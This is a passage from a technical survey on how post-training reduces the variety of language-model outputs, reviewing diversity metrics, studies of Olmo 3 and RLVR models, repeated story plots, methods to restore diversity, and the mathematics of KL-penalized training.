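No word appears twice, but every answer describes the same outcome. A second model describes four different outcomes in mostly the same words: "He came home rich", "He came home blind", "He came home married" and "He came home alone".

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens, and the distinct-n score is the number of different n-grams divided by the total. For single words, the first model scores 19/19, or 1, and the second scores 7/16, or 0.44. The score is therefore higher for the model with only one outcome. Karouzos and colleagues used a version that corrects for length, because longer texts naturally repeat more words. With U different n-grams among T in total, and a vocabulary of V tokens, it is

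U / (V · [1 − (1 − 1/V)^T]).

The denominator is the expected number of distinct items in T random draws from V equally likely ones. The score is averaged over n from 1 to 5. Repetition within a single response also lowers the score, so a model that keeps repeating itself within each response scores low even if its responses have nothing in common.

Embedding distance is one minus the cosine similarity of two responses' embeddings, averaged over all pairs. It is 0 for identical responses and close to 1 for unrelated ones. A good embedding model places "mariner" near "sailor", so the first model's answers should be close together. But the second model's answers might be just as close, since they are all about a sailor coming home.

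The Vendi score converts the same similarities into an effective number of distinct responses. For K responses, it uses a K-by-K table of the similarities, with every entry divided by K. The table's eigenvalues λ add up to 1, and the score is exp(−Σ λ ln λ). It is 1 if all the responses are identical and K if they are all unrelated. If every pair among the four answers has a similarity of 0.8, the eigenvalues are 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05, and the score is 1.8, even though all four answers describe the same outcome.

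Entailment-based diversity uses a classifier that estimates whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Karouzos and colleagues subtracted the probability of contradiction from the probability of implication, averaged the result over all pairs in both directions, and subtracted that average from 1. Responses that imply each other score near 0, unrelated ones near 1, and contradictory ones higher. Because such classifiers learn from single sentences, the researchers compared the sentences of two responses by position, first with first, second with second, and so on. Two tellings of the same plot can therefore look unrelated if one has an extra sentence at the start.

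Entropy over meaning classes is the measure closest to the effective number of plots in the earlier examples. In *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks*, Tan, Choy and colleagues (2026) sampled ten candidates for each step of a solution and put two in the same class if each implied the other. They then summed the candidates' probabilities within each class and computed the entropy of the totals.

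| Measure | Four wordings of one outcome | Four outcomes in similar wording |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct single words | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| Distinct word pairs | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Embedding distance, if every similarity is 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Vendi score, if every similarity is 0.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Entailment-based diversity | near 0 | near 1 |
| Entropy over equally likely meaning classes | 0 | 1.39 nats |

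Tan, Choy and colleagues also compared the measures with human judgment. On 50 problems that call for unusual uses of everyday objects, three annotators looked at pairs of models and chose the one with the broader range of ideas. Entropy over meaning classes agreed best with their choices, scoring 0.56 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Cosine similarity between embeddings was slightly behind at 0.49, and the distinct-n scores, which are based on word counts, were lower at 0.34 to 0.37.

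Meaning classes have weaknesses too. If one answer adds that the sailor brought back a parrot, the other answers no longer imply that one, so it becomes a class of its own. Weighting by probability is also risky for long texts, because the probabilities of two 500-token stories can easily differ by a factor of millions, so a single story could dominate the total. Counting the samples in each class avoids this second problem.

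### Variety across the stages of Olmo 3

Karouzos and colleagues applied four of these measures (all but entropy over meaning classes) to 13 saved versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. One was the base model, three came from successive stages of Olmo 3 Think, which reasons before it answers, and three came from Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers directly. The other six, named RL-Zero, were trained with RLVR directly from the base model. The 15 tasks included summaries, programs, mathematics, fiction and questions on contested topics. Each model wrote 16 responses per prompt at temperature 0.6, and most tasks had 500 prompts. The researchers removed Think's reasoning and compared only the final answers.

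On WritingPrompts, a collection of story prompts, lexical diversity (the length-corrected n-gram score) rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the final Think model, while embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The final Instruct model scored 0.79 and 0.20. GPT-4.1-mini, as judge, preferred the stories of both models to the base model's about 97 percent of the time. The researchers interpret these results to mean that aligned models express the same content in varied words.

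The low sampling temperature may explain part of the rise in lexical diversity, because it often makes base models repeat themselves, which would lower their n-gram score. At its recommended temperature of 1, the base model's lexical diversity was 0.36 instead of 0.23. Its embedding distance was also higher, at 0.59, so the low temperature exaggerates the gain in lexical diversity and slightly understates the loss in variety of meaning.

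The Vendi score, which fell from 6.9 to 2.6, is calculated from the same similarities as embedding distance, so the two aren't independent evidence, as Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge. The score also doesn't count plots. Sixteen stories that were all 0.20 apart would score 2.7, even if they were versions of one plot. Plot-level measures, covered in the next section, are better suited to counting plots. Sixteen samples also can't show the full range of a varied model. They would contain about 14 different plots if the model had 64 equally likely ones, and nearly 16 if it had 1,000.

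Variety in wording and variety in meaning sometimes fell together. Between the base model and final Think, lexical diversity rose on ten tasks and fell on five. On GSM8K, it fell from 0.45 to 0.32, and embedding distance fell from 0.17 to 0.05. The two measures diverged most on open-ended tasks. On PRISM, a set of conversations about values and contested topics, lexical diversity rose from 0.24 to 0.74 while embedding distance fell from 0.41 to 0.09.

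#### Losses by stage

The table shows how embedding distance changed at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's and averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Models | SFT | DPO | RLVR | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Think lost most of its variety in SFT, where it learned from the solutions of two models. Instruct's SFT appears to have done less damage, but it started from Think's SFT model, not from the base model. Instruct trained on data from more sources and regained part of the variety Think had lost, but DPO then removed much of what it had regained. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the training data affect when a model loses variety, and that DPO had little left to remove from Think. However, because the two families had different starting points, the comparison doesn't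 isolate the effect of the data.

RL-Zero retained 93 percent of the variety, so reinforcement learning need not destroy it. One reason may be that the training changed these models little. The judge preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time, and their accuracy on GSM8K was 50 to 61 percent, compared with 56 percent for the base model and 93 percent for final Think. But one RL-Zero model changed a great deal after extended training on code. It solved 66.5 percent of the problems in the programming test HumanEval on the first attempt, up from 1.6 percent, and the embedding distance between its programs was slightly higher than the base model's (0.44 against 0.41). Among correct programs alone, the distance was lower (0.07 against 0.12), but the base model wrote too few of these for a firm comparison.

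Karouzos and colleagues also made the Think models answer without reasoning first. They report that this didn't restore variety, which suggests that the loss comes from the trained weights, not the format of the answer. Their figures for summaries of Reddit posts, from the TL;DR dataset, are an exception. Embedding distance doubled from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35. The summaries also got worse, with the judge preferring only 12.5 percent of them to the human-written references, down from 38 percent.

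### Token entropy and answer entropy

Variety can also change separately from uncertainty at individual tokens. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after RLVR on five mathematics benchmarks, with 32 responses to each problem. Token entropy is the average entropy per token, as in the branching factor. They computed answer entropy from how often each extracted final answer occurred. The table gives averages over the five benchmarks, with entropies in nats.

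| Trained model | Accuracy before and after | Token entropy before and after | Answer entropy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B | 54.5% → 65.4% | 0.44 → 0.52 | 1.30 → 0.66 |
| DAPO-32B | 43.0% → 61.3% | 0.18 → 0.29 | 1.61 → 0.61 |
| AceReason-7B | 69.2% → 75.2% | 0.37 → 0.23 | 0.75 → 0.50 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 69.2% → 74.7% | 0.37 → 0.16 | 0.75 → 0.54 |
| AceReason-14B | 75.4% → 79.6% | 0.33 → 0.14 | 0.54 → 0.38 |

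Answer entropy fell in all five models. In ProRL and DAPO-32B, token entropy rose at the same time, so these models became less certain about the next token but more consistent in their final answers. For DAPO-32B, the effective number of answers dropped from about 5 to 1.8. AceReason-7B and Skywork-OR1-7B started from the same model, yet Skywork ended with lower token entropy and higher answer entropy than AceReason on all five benchmarks.

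This is possible because most of the uncertainty in a long response has nothing to do with its answer. The response determines the answer, so the entropy of the response splits exactly:

H(response) = H(answer) + H(response given its answer).

ProRL's responses averaged 6,479 tokens with an entropy of 0.52 nats per token, or roughly 3,400 nats per response. Its answer entropy was 0.66 nats, and with 32 samples, answer entropy can't exceed ln 32, or 3.47 nats. If a model with responses of that length went from 32 different answers to one and nothing else changed, its average token entropy would fall by only about 0.0005 nats. A small increase in the variety of wording or reasoning would more than offset this. Losing a few nats over a whole response barely changes a per-token average, which is also why losing 63 plots hardly affects the average per-token KL.

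Suppose a base model chooses between two methods at the start of a problem, and one of them leads to a wrong answer. After training, it chooses among four methods that all work, and then among four ways of checking the result. The trained model makes more choices, each with more options, but always gives the same answer. Response length alone doesn't explain the pattern, because ProRL's responses became shorter (from 10,422 tokens to 6,479) while DAPO-32B's became longer (from 1,426 to 4,989).

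Lower answer entropy is often desirable, since a mathematics problem usually has one correct answer. Wu and colleagues also counted wrong and unfinished answers, so a model that makes fewer mistakes has lower entropy even if it still uses every valid method. Their measurements therefore don't show whether a model lost methods.

### A case from image generation

In some image generators, training cannot change the entropy of a single step at all. A flow model starts from random noise and refines it into an image over many steps. During reinforcement learning, the network predicts a mean at each step and the program adds Gaussian noise to it, with the variance v set in advance. The entropy of a step in d dimensions is

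(d/2) ln(2πe·v),

which doesn't depend on the network. Training can move the means toward a single kind of image, but the entropy stays the same.

Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails*, measured variety in the image model FLUX.dev. They used reinforcement learning to raise a score that predicts which images people prefer, then generated 100 images for each of 85 prompts. The Vendi score, a measure of variety, fell from 5.14 to 2.82 when computed with one set of image embeddings. Adding a reward for the entropy of the model's steps didn't prevent the drop, with a Vendi score of 2.74. Rewarding entropy measured in an embedding space instead kept the Vendi score at 4.52.

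Unlike in the image case, training can change a language model's token entropy. The image case also shows a limit of entropy, not of KL divergence. The KL divergence between two such steps is the squared distance between their means divided by 2v, so it increases when the means move apart.

### How much of the lost variety was useful

#### Wrong answers

Some of the variety in a base model's responses comes from mistakes, which training is meant to remove. To see how much of the lost variety this explains, Karouzos and colleagues recomputed embedding distance for correct responses only. On GSM8K, it fell from 0.135 in the base model to 0.050 in final Think, so the correct solutions also became much more alike. Across the mathematics tasks, they attribute 57 to 64 percent of the total loss to narrowing among correct responses. The share was 83 percent on a test of following precise instructions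 but less than 10 percent on HumanEval, where most of the lost variety was in programs that didn't work.

Variety among correct answers can be useful. On algebra problems, the RL-Zero model trained on mathematics and Think without its reasoning were both about 49 percent accurate, but the RL-Zero model's correct solutions were twice as far apart as Think's. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the RL-Zero model's accuracy by 15 points, compared with 7 for Think. One reason is that near-identical solutions are likely to share the same mistakes.

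Wu and colleagues found that training can also make some correct answers too rare to find. They gave ProRL and its reference model up to 8,192 attempts at each mathematics problem and 2,048 at other questions. There were 2,400 questions that both models solved, 163 that only the reference model solved, and 36 that only ProRL solved. In the other seven pairs of models, training also lost more solved questions than it gained, though often by only a few.

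In their comparison of training methods, SFT did better than DAPO when the models had many attempts at each problem, which seems to conflict with the Olmo results. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same problems with each method. On the Minerva benchmark, the DAPO model was ahead on the first attempt (40.8 to 36.0 percent), but with 256 attempts the SFT model solved 66.9 percent of the problems, the original model 63.2 percent, and the DAPO model 55.2 percent. The two studies measured different things, and SFT can teach a model to solve new problems while making its solutions to each problem more alike.

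#### Variety among good outputs

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* that variety is useful only among outputs of acceptable quality. They gave Llama models at different stages of training 108 open-ended programming tasks that specified the input but not what the program should do with it. Each model wrote 32 programs per task. A program counted as valid if it ran without errors and returned a result on every test input. Two valid programs counted as having the same meaning if they returned the same results on every test input.

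By this quality-adjusted measure, preference-tuned models were more diverse than base or SFT models. But among valid programs alone, they produced more duplicates than SFT models. For example, in 100 attempts each, one model might write 40 valid programs, 30 of them distinct, while another writes 90, 45 of them distinct. A larger share of the second model's valid programs are duplicates, but it still gives its user more distinct programs that work. That advantage might not last over many more attempts if the second model has a smaller range and starts to run out of new programs.

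Their formula also makes the comparison harder to interpret. It scores each pair of programs 1 if they differ and 0 if they don't, and it counts a valid program and a broken one as different. A model that produces 16 broken programs and 16 copies of one valid program would therefore score 0.52 out of 1, although it produced only one distinct valid program. Making fewer errors can be enough to raise a base model's score.

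For stories, they had a language model rate quality and similarity from 0 to 1, then multiplied the two stories' quality scores together and by one minus their similarity. Preference-tuned models again scored higher than base models, although their stories were much more alike. Multiplying by quality twice gives it a lot of weight. For example, two base-model stories with quality 0.3 and similarity 0.1 score 0.08, while two aligned stories with quality 0.9 and similarity 0.6 score 0.32. A reader who wants a different story each time may still prefer the base model, despite its lower score.

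#### Several answers in one

A single response from an aligned model may include what the base model spread over several responses. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2024) tested this on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and its chat version, using 434 questions about disputed topics. Word overlap between responses to the same question rose from 0.17 in the base model to 0.36 in the chat model, while average length increased elevenfold. Most of the base model's responses took one side, and the chat model's more often presented both. GPT-4 rated how helpful each base response was and how much of its content appeared in the chat model's response. Base responses with a lot of content missing from the chat model's response were mostly rated unhelpful.

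This explains part of the loss for questions where one response can list several views. It applies much less to fiction, since one story usually can't contain the plots of several others. Even for disputed questions, a model that always presents both sides no longer argues for just one, which a user might have wanted.

#### Entailment scores that stay high

In the Olmo study, entailment-based diversity often fell little or not at all. On WritingPrompts, it was 1.16 for the base model and 1.12 for the final Think model. On WildBench, a set of real user requests, it rose from 1.06 to 1.09, while embedding distance fell by about half. Karouzos and colleagues take the high scores on stories as evidence that post-trained models still write logically distinct narratives.

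The scores are weak evidence for that because the classifier compares sentences at the same position. Two stories with the same plot can score near 1 because their fifth sentences describe different moments. Scoring several deliberate retellings of one plot would show how high the scores get when the plot doesn't vary.

The measure is more informative for short answers that make comparable claims. On GSM8K, it fell from 1.08 in the base model to 0.70 in final Think, in line with the other measures. When Think answered without reasoning, it rose to 0.87, but accuracy fell by 18 points and embedding distance didn't change. The researchers attribute the rise to more varied wrong answers.

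## Stories that repeat their plots, and attempts to restore variety

Embedding distances can show that a model's stories are alike, but not what they have in common. Several studies from 2026 looked for repetition in names, settings, plots and emotions. Some tested only aligned models, so they show that the stories repeat but not that alignment is the cause.

### Names and settings

For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four aligned models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think. Each model answered each of five versions of the request "Write a story" 1,000 times. The word "lighthouse" appeared in 51.2 percent of the stories, "keeper" in 48.1 percent and the name "Elias" in 26.5 percent. More than half of Claude's stories were titled "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

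The paper's main figure is that 88.3 percent of the stories contain at least one of 11 words. Hamilton and Mimno chose those words because they were the most common names, professions and places in the same stories, so the figure was bound to be high. The comparison with human writing is more informative. The name "Elias" occurs 2,428 times per million words in the models' stories and 2.7 times per million in a collection of contemporary novels.

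A model can come to repeat a setting with little KL divergence per token. Suppose a reference model puts a lighthouse in 1 percent of its stories. Raising that share to 51.2 percent, without otherwise changing the stories with or without lighthouses, gives a KL divergence of 1.67 nats per story. The stories in the study averaged 640 words, or perhaps 850 tokens, so the divergence would be about 0.002 nats per token. The actual divergence is unknown because the study included no base model.

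The training data do not explain the lighthouses in any simple way. Olmo's developers publish their data, and the 11 words are rare in the pretraining text. Only about 3.8 percent of the 78,958 stories in the post-training data contain at least one of them. The share is 3.0 percent in the SFT data, 8.0 percent in the DPO data and 10.9 percent in the reinforcement-learning data.

Preference training could amplify a small advantage. Under the formula for the penalized optimum, with β at 0.1, lighthouse stories would need a reward only 0.46 points higher than other stories to rise from 1 percent of stories to 51.2 percent. The counts can't confirm this, because Hamilton and Mimno looked only at the preferred response in each DPO pair. If the rejected responses mention lighthouses just as often, the pairs don't reward mentioning them. Hamilton and Mimno suggest, but did not test, that alignment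 teaches models to avoid copyrighted characters and adult content, both common in the other post-training stories, and so leaves the "safest" material.

### Plots reduced to one sentence

Two stories about a keeper called Elias can still have different plots. Azad and Baten (2026), in *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse*, compared plots more directly. They took 87 human stories written for three Reddit prompts, one of which was for a story of at most 100 words about a parachute that fails to open. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each wrote 50 stories per prompt. GPT-5.4 then summarized each human and model story in one sentence covering the protagonist, situation, conflict and outcome. The researchers embedded the summaries and divided the average distance between a model's stories by the average distance between the human ones. A ratio of 1 means the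 model's stories are as varied as those of different people.

| Model | Ratio for full stories | Ratio for one-sentence plots |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.45 | 0.52 |

The ratios are higher for plots than for full stories, so some of the sameness is in the prose. But the generated plots are still only a little more than half as far apart as the human ones. Like other embedding distances, this measure doesn't count distinct plots. It also compares one model with many people, and a base model might also be less varied than a group of people.

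Azad and Baten also told the models to write as people with 32 different personality profiles. The ratios for full stories rose to 0.62 for GPT-5.4, 0.70 for Claude and 0.72 for Gemini. So an aligned model can write more varied stories when the prompt specifies some of the choices. The instructions called for differences in tone and imagery as well as content, so the plots may have changed less than these figures suggest.

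### Theme, emotion and style from base model to RLVR

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, compared the 32-billion-parameter OLMo base model with three aligned versions, taken after SFT, DPO and RLVR. Each of the four models continued 3,023 stories from *The New Yorker*, 230 stories that recruited writers wrote in workshops, and 100 stories from a self-publishing site. The researchers cut every story at four points, from 40 to 90 percent of the way through, and sampled five continuations at each cut.

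They measured theme by taking the embedding distance between each sentence and the next, then dividing the standard deviation of these distances by their mean. This ratio is high when a story dwells on one subject and then jumps to another. For the *New Yorker* stories, the ratio was 0.105 in the human endings, 0.096 in the base model's, 0.089 after SFT, 0.081 after DPO, and still 0.081 after RLVR.

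For emotion, a classifier labeled each sentence. The table gives approximate shares for the *New Yorker* stories.

| Label | Human | Base model | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 20% | 47% | 7.5% |
| Surprise or curiosity | 21% | 33% | 13% |
| Neutral | 29% | 13% | 45% |

Before alignment, the model wrote with more drama than humans do, and afterward it wrote with less. Li and colleagues write that the RLVR model ended up further from human writing than the base model, but their figures don't support this when measured in percentage points. The RLVR model is closer than the base model to the human share for conflict and for surprise or curiosity, and the two are equally far from it for neutral sentences.

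Neither measure addresses variety across stories, since a model could write calm, evenly paced stories with a new plot every time. The study's measure of style is more relevant because it compares whole continuations, using embeddings trained to ignore content. Across continuations of different *New Yorker* stories, the base model's variance in style was six times the human level. It fell to 0.84 times the human level after SFT and to about half after DPO and RLVR. Among five continuations of the same passage, the variance fell to 83 percent of the base model's level after SFT and to around 40 percent of it after DPO and RLVR. So SFT removed most of the difference in style between continuations of different stories, but DPO did more than SFT to reduce the difference between continuations of the same story.

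The base model received only the text of the story, whereas the others received it with an instruction in a chat format, so some of the change at SFT may come from the prompt. Each story's opening also fixed its characters and setting, leaving less room for plot differences than a request for a new story would. Li and colleagues also compared base and aligned versions of Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, and the share of sentences showing conflict, surprise or curiosity fell in all three families. They didn't measure KL divergence, so their results can't show whether the stage that narrowed the style most also changed the token probabilities most.

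Some training methods try to preserve diversity, but developers usually judge them by word counts or embedding distances. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a 2026 workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, examined two other features of fiction: the emotional arc and the type of opening. Variety in both collapsed even under diversity-preserving training. The paper tentatively attributes this to training that exploits and amplifies preferences implicit in its feedback. For example, if raters slightly prefer stories that end in hope, training could make nearly every story end that way, and a method that rewards varied wording would not prevent it.

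### Letting the base model write some of the words

If an aligned model loses its variety at a small number of content choices, letting the base model make those choices should restore much of it. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called BACo that does something close to this without further training. Two models take turns writing one response, as in the token swaps on mathematics problems, but here the aim is variety.

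They first measured the gap between Llama-3-8B and its instruction-tuned version. Each model wrote ten responses to open-ended requests from real users. A classifier grouped responses with equivalent content, and a reward model scored their quality.

| Model | Distinct groups among ten responses | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 8.13 | 1.28 |
| Aligned | 2.58 | 7.62 |

By these figures, the base model is 3.15 times as diverse and the aligned model scores 5.95 times as high on quality. The second ratio has little meaning because a reward model's zero point is arbitrary. Adding 10 to every score would leave the ranking unchanged but reduce the ratio to 1.56. The count of groups also includes poor responses, so ten irrelevant answers could form ten groups.

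#### How the routing works

BACo generates a response as follows:

1. The aligned model writes the first token, because Wang and colleagues found that this prevents many bad responses.
2. At the start of each new word, both models compute their next-token probabilities.
3. A fixed rule, the router, uses those probabilities or the predicted tokens to choose one of the models.
4. The chosen model writes the whole word, since switching partway through could produce a misspelling.
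5. The response ends only when the end marker is the aligned model's most likely token.

The simplest useful rule uses the base model whenever the base model's top token has a probability below a threshold. With a higher threshold, the base model generates more of the words. The best rule adds an exception: it uses the aligned model wherever the aligned model's top token is punctuation or formatting.

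The researchers tested each rule at many thresholds and plotted diversity against quality. They scaled both axes to run from 0 to 1 and took the area under the curve, so a larger area means more diversity at the same quality. The table gives averages over several diversity measures on NoveltyBench, a set of short requests with many good answers.

| When the base model writes the next word | Area, diversity of wording | Area, diversity of meaning |
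|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.493 | 0.409 |
| When a separate language model judges that the text could go several ways | 0.302 | 0.254 |
| When both models' next tokens are content words | 0.419 | 0.382 |
| When its top token is unlikely | 0.433 | 0.397 |
| When its entropy is high, except at punctuation and formatting | 0.466 | 0.427 |
| When its top token is unlikely, except at punctuation and formatting | 0.495 | 0.452 |

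Wang and colleagues conclude that random switching mainly varies the wording. When they measured diversity by entropy over meaning classes, the random rule never gave the best available trade-off. But its average area for meaning, 0.409, is higher than either simple rule's, so the case for choosing positions carefully is weaker than their conclusion suggests. Random switching also lets the base model generate some of the branching tokens, so a better test would let it generate tokens only where it is confident. If the variety comes from uncertain positions, that rule should restore almost none of it.

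Nudging, described earlier, comes close to such a test because the aligned model takes over exactly where the base model is uncertain. Its area for meaning on NoveltyBench was only 0.161, compared with 0.452 for the best BACo rule, which mostly gives those positions to the base model. This is better evidence that uncertain positions matter, although the areas also depend on quality.

The variety also has to come from the base model. Replacing the base model with a second aligned model, while keeping the same rule, reduced the average area over all measures from 0.474 to 0.014.

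#### Gains and limits

Wang and colleagues report that their method, which needs no training, jointly improved diversity and quality by 21.3 percent over the strongest competing training-free method across three kinds of task. In a test with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, 15 percent of the method's response pairs had an embedding similarity below 0.6, compared with 8 percent for the better of two standard sampling methods at equal quality.

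Four annotators compared short outputs from BACo and the aligned model. They judged BACo's content more diverse for 77 percent of NoveltyBench prompts and 58 percent of real user requests. They also rated its quality higher, at 4.04 out of 5 on NoveltyBench against 2.83 for the aligned model. But the researchers had adjusted both systems to earn similar automatic quality scores, which could mean running the aligned model at a high temperature. In one published example its temperature was 1.45, and two of its three responses ended in gibberish. The aligned model's ordinary output would probably have received higher quality ratings.

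The base model contributed most near the start of a response and less as the text went on, in line with the falling branching factor. A story can still vary after a fixed opening phrase. In the paper's example, the response began with "Here is a story about a girl and her dog" at every threshold, but the girl's name (Mary, Lily or Sarah) and the events of her afternoon varied.

Results were weakest for long fiction, where the models had to continue film synopses. BACo's area for diversity of meaning was 0.174, above the aligned model's 0.106 but below nudging's 0.194. The aligned model alone, at various temperatures, supplied 44 percent of the best trade-offs between diversity and quality, while BACo supplied 20 percent. BACo did increase variety in where turning points occurred and in how emotional intensity rose and fell. But the turning-point measure records only positions, so two stories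 with different events at the same points would count as identical. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) predicts that token-level decoding methods are unlikely to restore variety in narratives, though it did not test any. BACo's results on fiction are too mixed to confirm or refute that prediction.

Wang and colleagues don't report how far BACo's output diverges from the aligned model's, although they have nearly everything needed to calculate it. The divergence is zero wherever the aligned model writes, and elsewhere it is the KL divergence between the base and aligned models' next-token distributions, which the program has already computed. Adding up these terms would give the sequence-level KL, apart from a small correction for the rule about endings. The individual terms would show whether the extra variety comes from a few large divergences or from small ones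 throughout the text.

In *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment*, Samuel, Chang and Iyyer (2026) use the same pair of models to create training data. The base model writes responses, the aligned model rewrites them, and a filter removes any that are unsafe or ignore the instructions. They then train the aligned model with DPO on preference pairs built from these candidates. The approach assumes that the aligned model can reword the base model's responses without losing their ideas.

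### Choosing the content before writing

In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) apply the same split between meaning and wording inside one model. They argue that SFT should change how a model writes about a given subject, but should often leave its choice of subjects unchanged. Ordinary SFT changes both because its training examples cover a narrower range of subjects than the pretraining text.

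Their method, annotation-anchored training, makes the content visible as labels:

1. Another language model labels each passage of the pretraining text with its topic, location, characters and similar details. The new model learns to write the labels first and then the passage.
2. In SFT, each example consists of a prompt, labels and a response. The training loss covers the response but almost never the labels, so training doesn't directly push the model toward the subjects in the examples.
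3. In use, the model reads a prompt, writes labels of its own and then writes a response that fits them. The user sees only the response.

In one example, the labels were "LOCATION:Baghdad" and "ENTITY:Mir Hussein", and the model wrote a story about a woman drawn to a shadowy figure named Mir Hussein. The model with ordinary SFT answered the same prompt with a story about a girl named Alice in a tiny cottage.

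Springer and colleagues trained models of three sizes from scratch and had them write stories beginning "Once upon a time". A language model described every story using one word for each of eight attributes, including the main character's name, the location, the genre and a summary. The score is the entropy of each attribute's words across stories, averaged over the attributes.

| Model | 0.6 billion parameters | 1 billion | 2.5 billion |
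|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 8.24 | 8.47 | 8.56 |
| Base, pretrained with labels | 8.51 | 8.27 | 8.27 |
| Ordinary SFT | 6.86 | 6.64 | 6.88 |
| Annotation-anchored | 7.87 | 7.67 | 8.30 |
| Annotation-anchored, but writing no labels first | 6.26 | 6.48 | 7.01 |

For the largest model, ordinary SFT lowered the score by 1.68, while the new method lowered it by only 0.26, a drop about 85 percent smaller. The drop was 73 percent smaller for the smallest model and 56 percent smaller for the middle one. On standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, the largest model averaged 62.3 percent with the new method and 62.4 percent with ordinary SFT.

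The last two rows of the table are the most useful for finding where variety is lost, because they come from the same weights. The largest model's stories are about as varied as the base model's when it writes labels first, but hardly more varied than after ordinary SFT when it goes straight to the story. The model can still write many kinds of story, but it rarely starts them unless it first chooses the content explicitly. This supports the idea that most of the variety is lost at a few content choices, at least in these small models, which went through SFT but no preference training.

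In a separate experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the largest model on about 200,000 short stories covering 5, 14 or 48 topics. After ordinary SFT, more varied examples led to more varied output. This effect was much weaker with the new method. Narrow examples can therefore cause collapse, but the small share of lighthouse stories in Olmo's post-training fiction suggests that they are not the only cause.

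The size of the benefit depends on which model describes the stories. The largest anchored model scored 1.42 higher than ordinary SFT when the language model that wrote the training labels also described the stories, and 0.71 higher at the same temperature when GPT-5.4 described them. Leaving the labels out of the loss doesn't keep the model's labels fixed, because training on the responses changes the same weights. The two smaller models scored about 0.6 lower than the base model that had also learned to write labels.

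Pretraining with labels appears to be necessary, so anyone who already has a model would need to pretrain a new one to use the method. When the researchers added labels only during SFT, the 1-billion-parameter model scored 7.06, closer to ordinary SFT than to the full method. That version also learned the labels in the SFT examples, so the test changed two things at once. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) instead continues pretraining an existing base model on varied creative writing, then restores its ability to follow instructions and uses reinforcement learning to encourage diversity.

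The paper reports no KL divergence for the ordinary or the anchored models, but its entropies allow a rough estimate. If the scores are in bits, like the paper's topic entropies, the largest model's loss of 1.68 under ordinary SFT equals 1.16 nats. For one attribute whose values were equally likely in the base model, that loss would add 0.0023 nats per token to the KL divergence over a 512-token story, the longest the experiment allowed. Eight such attributes, if independent, would add 0.018. SFT usually also changes wording at many positions, so the lost variety in content could be a small part of the total divergence.

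When a model writes labels before its story, the divergence in its choice of labels can be measured directly. By the chain rule, the KL terms up to the end of the labels sum to that divergence, and the remaining terms sum to the divergence in the writing once the labels are fixed. An ordinary KL penalty adds the two together, and Springer and colleagues note that such penalties don't distinguish which properties of the original model to preserve.

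## What a stronger KL penalty does to diversity

Raising β penalizes each nat of divergence more heavily. In theory, this usually keeps more of the reference model's plots, but the β required can be well above common settings. Experiments have given conflicting results, and in one of them a stronger penalty reduced diversity.

### The optimum of the penalized objective

The formula for the optimum, given earlier without proof, follows from a short rearrangement. For one prompt, let π* stand for ρ(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z. Taking logarithms gives

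r(y) = β ln [π*(y) / ρ(y)] + β ln Z.

Substituting this for the reward in the objective gives

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ ρ) = β ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The term β ln Z doesn't depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when π equals π*. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) argue that this target distribution, rather than the training algorithm, is the place to look for the cause of collapse. In logarithms, the earlier rule for the odds between two responses a and b is

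ln [π*(a) / π*(b)] = ln [ρ(a) / ρ(b)] + [r(a) − r(b)] / β.

Suppose the reference model writes two plots equally often, and the reward model scores one of them 0.2 higher. With β at 0.05, the reward difference divided by β is 4, so the odds in favor of the higher-scoring plot become e⁴, or about 55 to 1. The KL divergence is 0.60 nats, which is 0.0012 per token over 500 tokens. The penalty is 0.05 × 0.60, or 0.03, while the average reward rises by about 0.10. Training removes nearly all stories with the lower-scoring plot because the gain in reward is about three times the penalty.

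| β | Share of the favored plot | Effective number of plots | KL (nats) | Gain in average reward | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | over 99.9999% | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.100 | 0.007 |
| 0.05 | 98.2% | 1.09 | 0.60 | 0.096 | 0.030 |
| 0.1 | 88.1% | 1.44 | 0.33 | 0.076 | 0.033 |
| 0.2 | 73.1% | 1.79 | 0.11 | 0.046 | 0.022 |
| 0.5 | 59.9% | 1.96 | 0.02 | 0.020 | 0.010 |

The penalty's effect depends only on the ratio of the reward gap to β, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. A β of 0.05, for example, can constrain the model tightly with one reward model and loosely with another.

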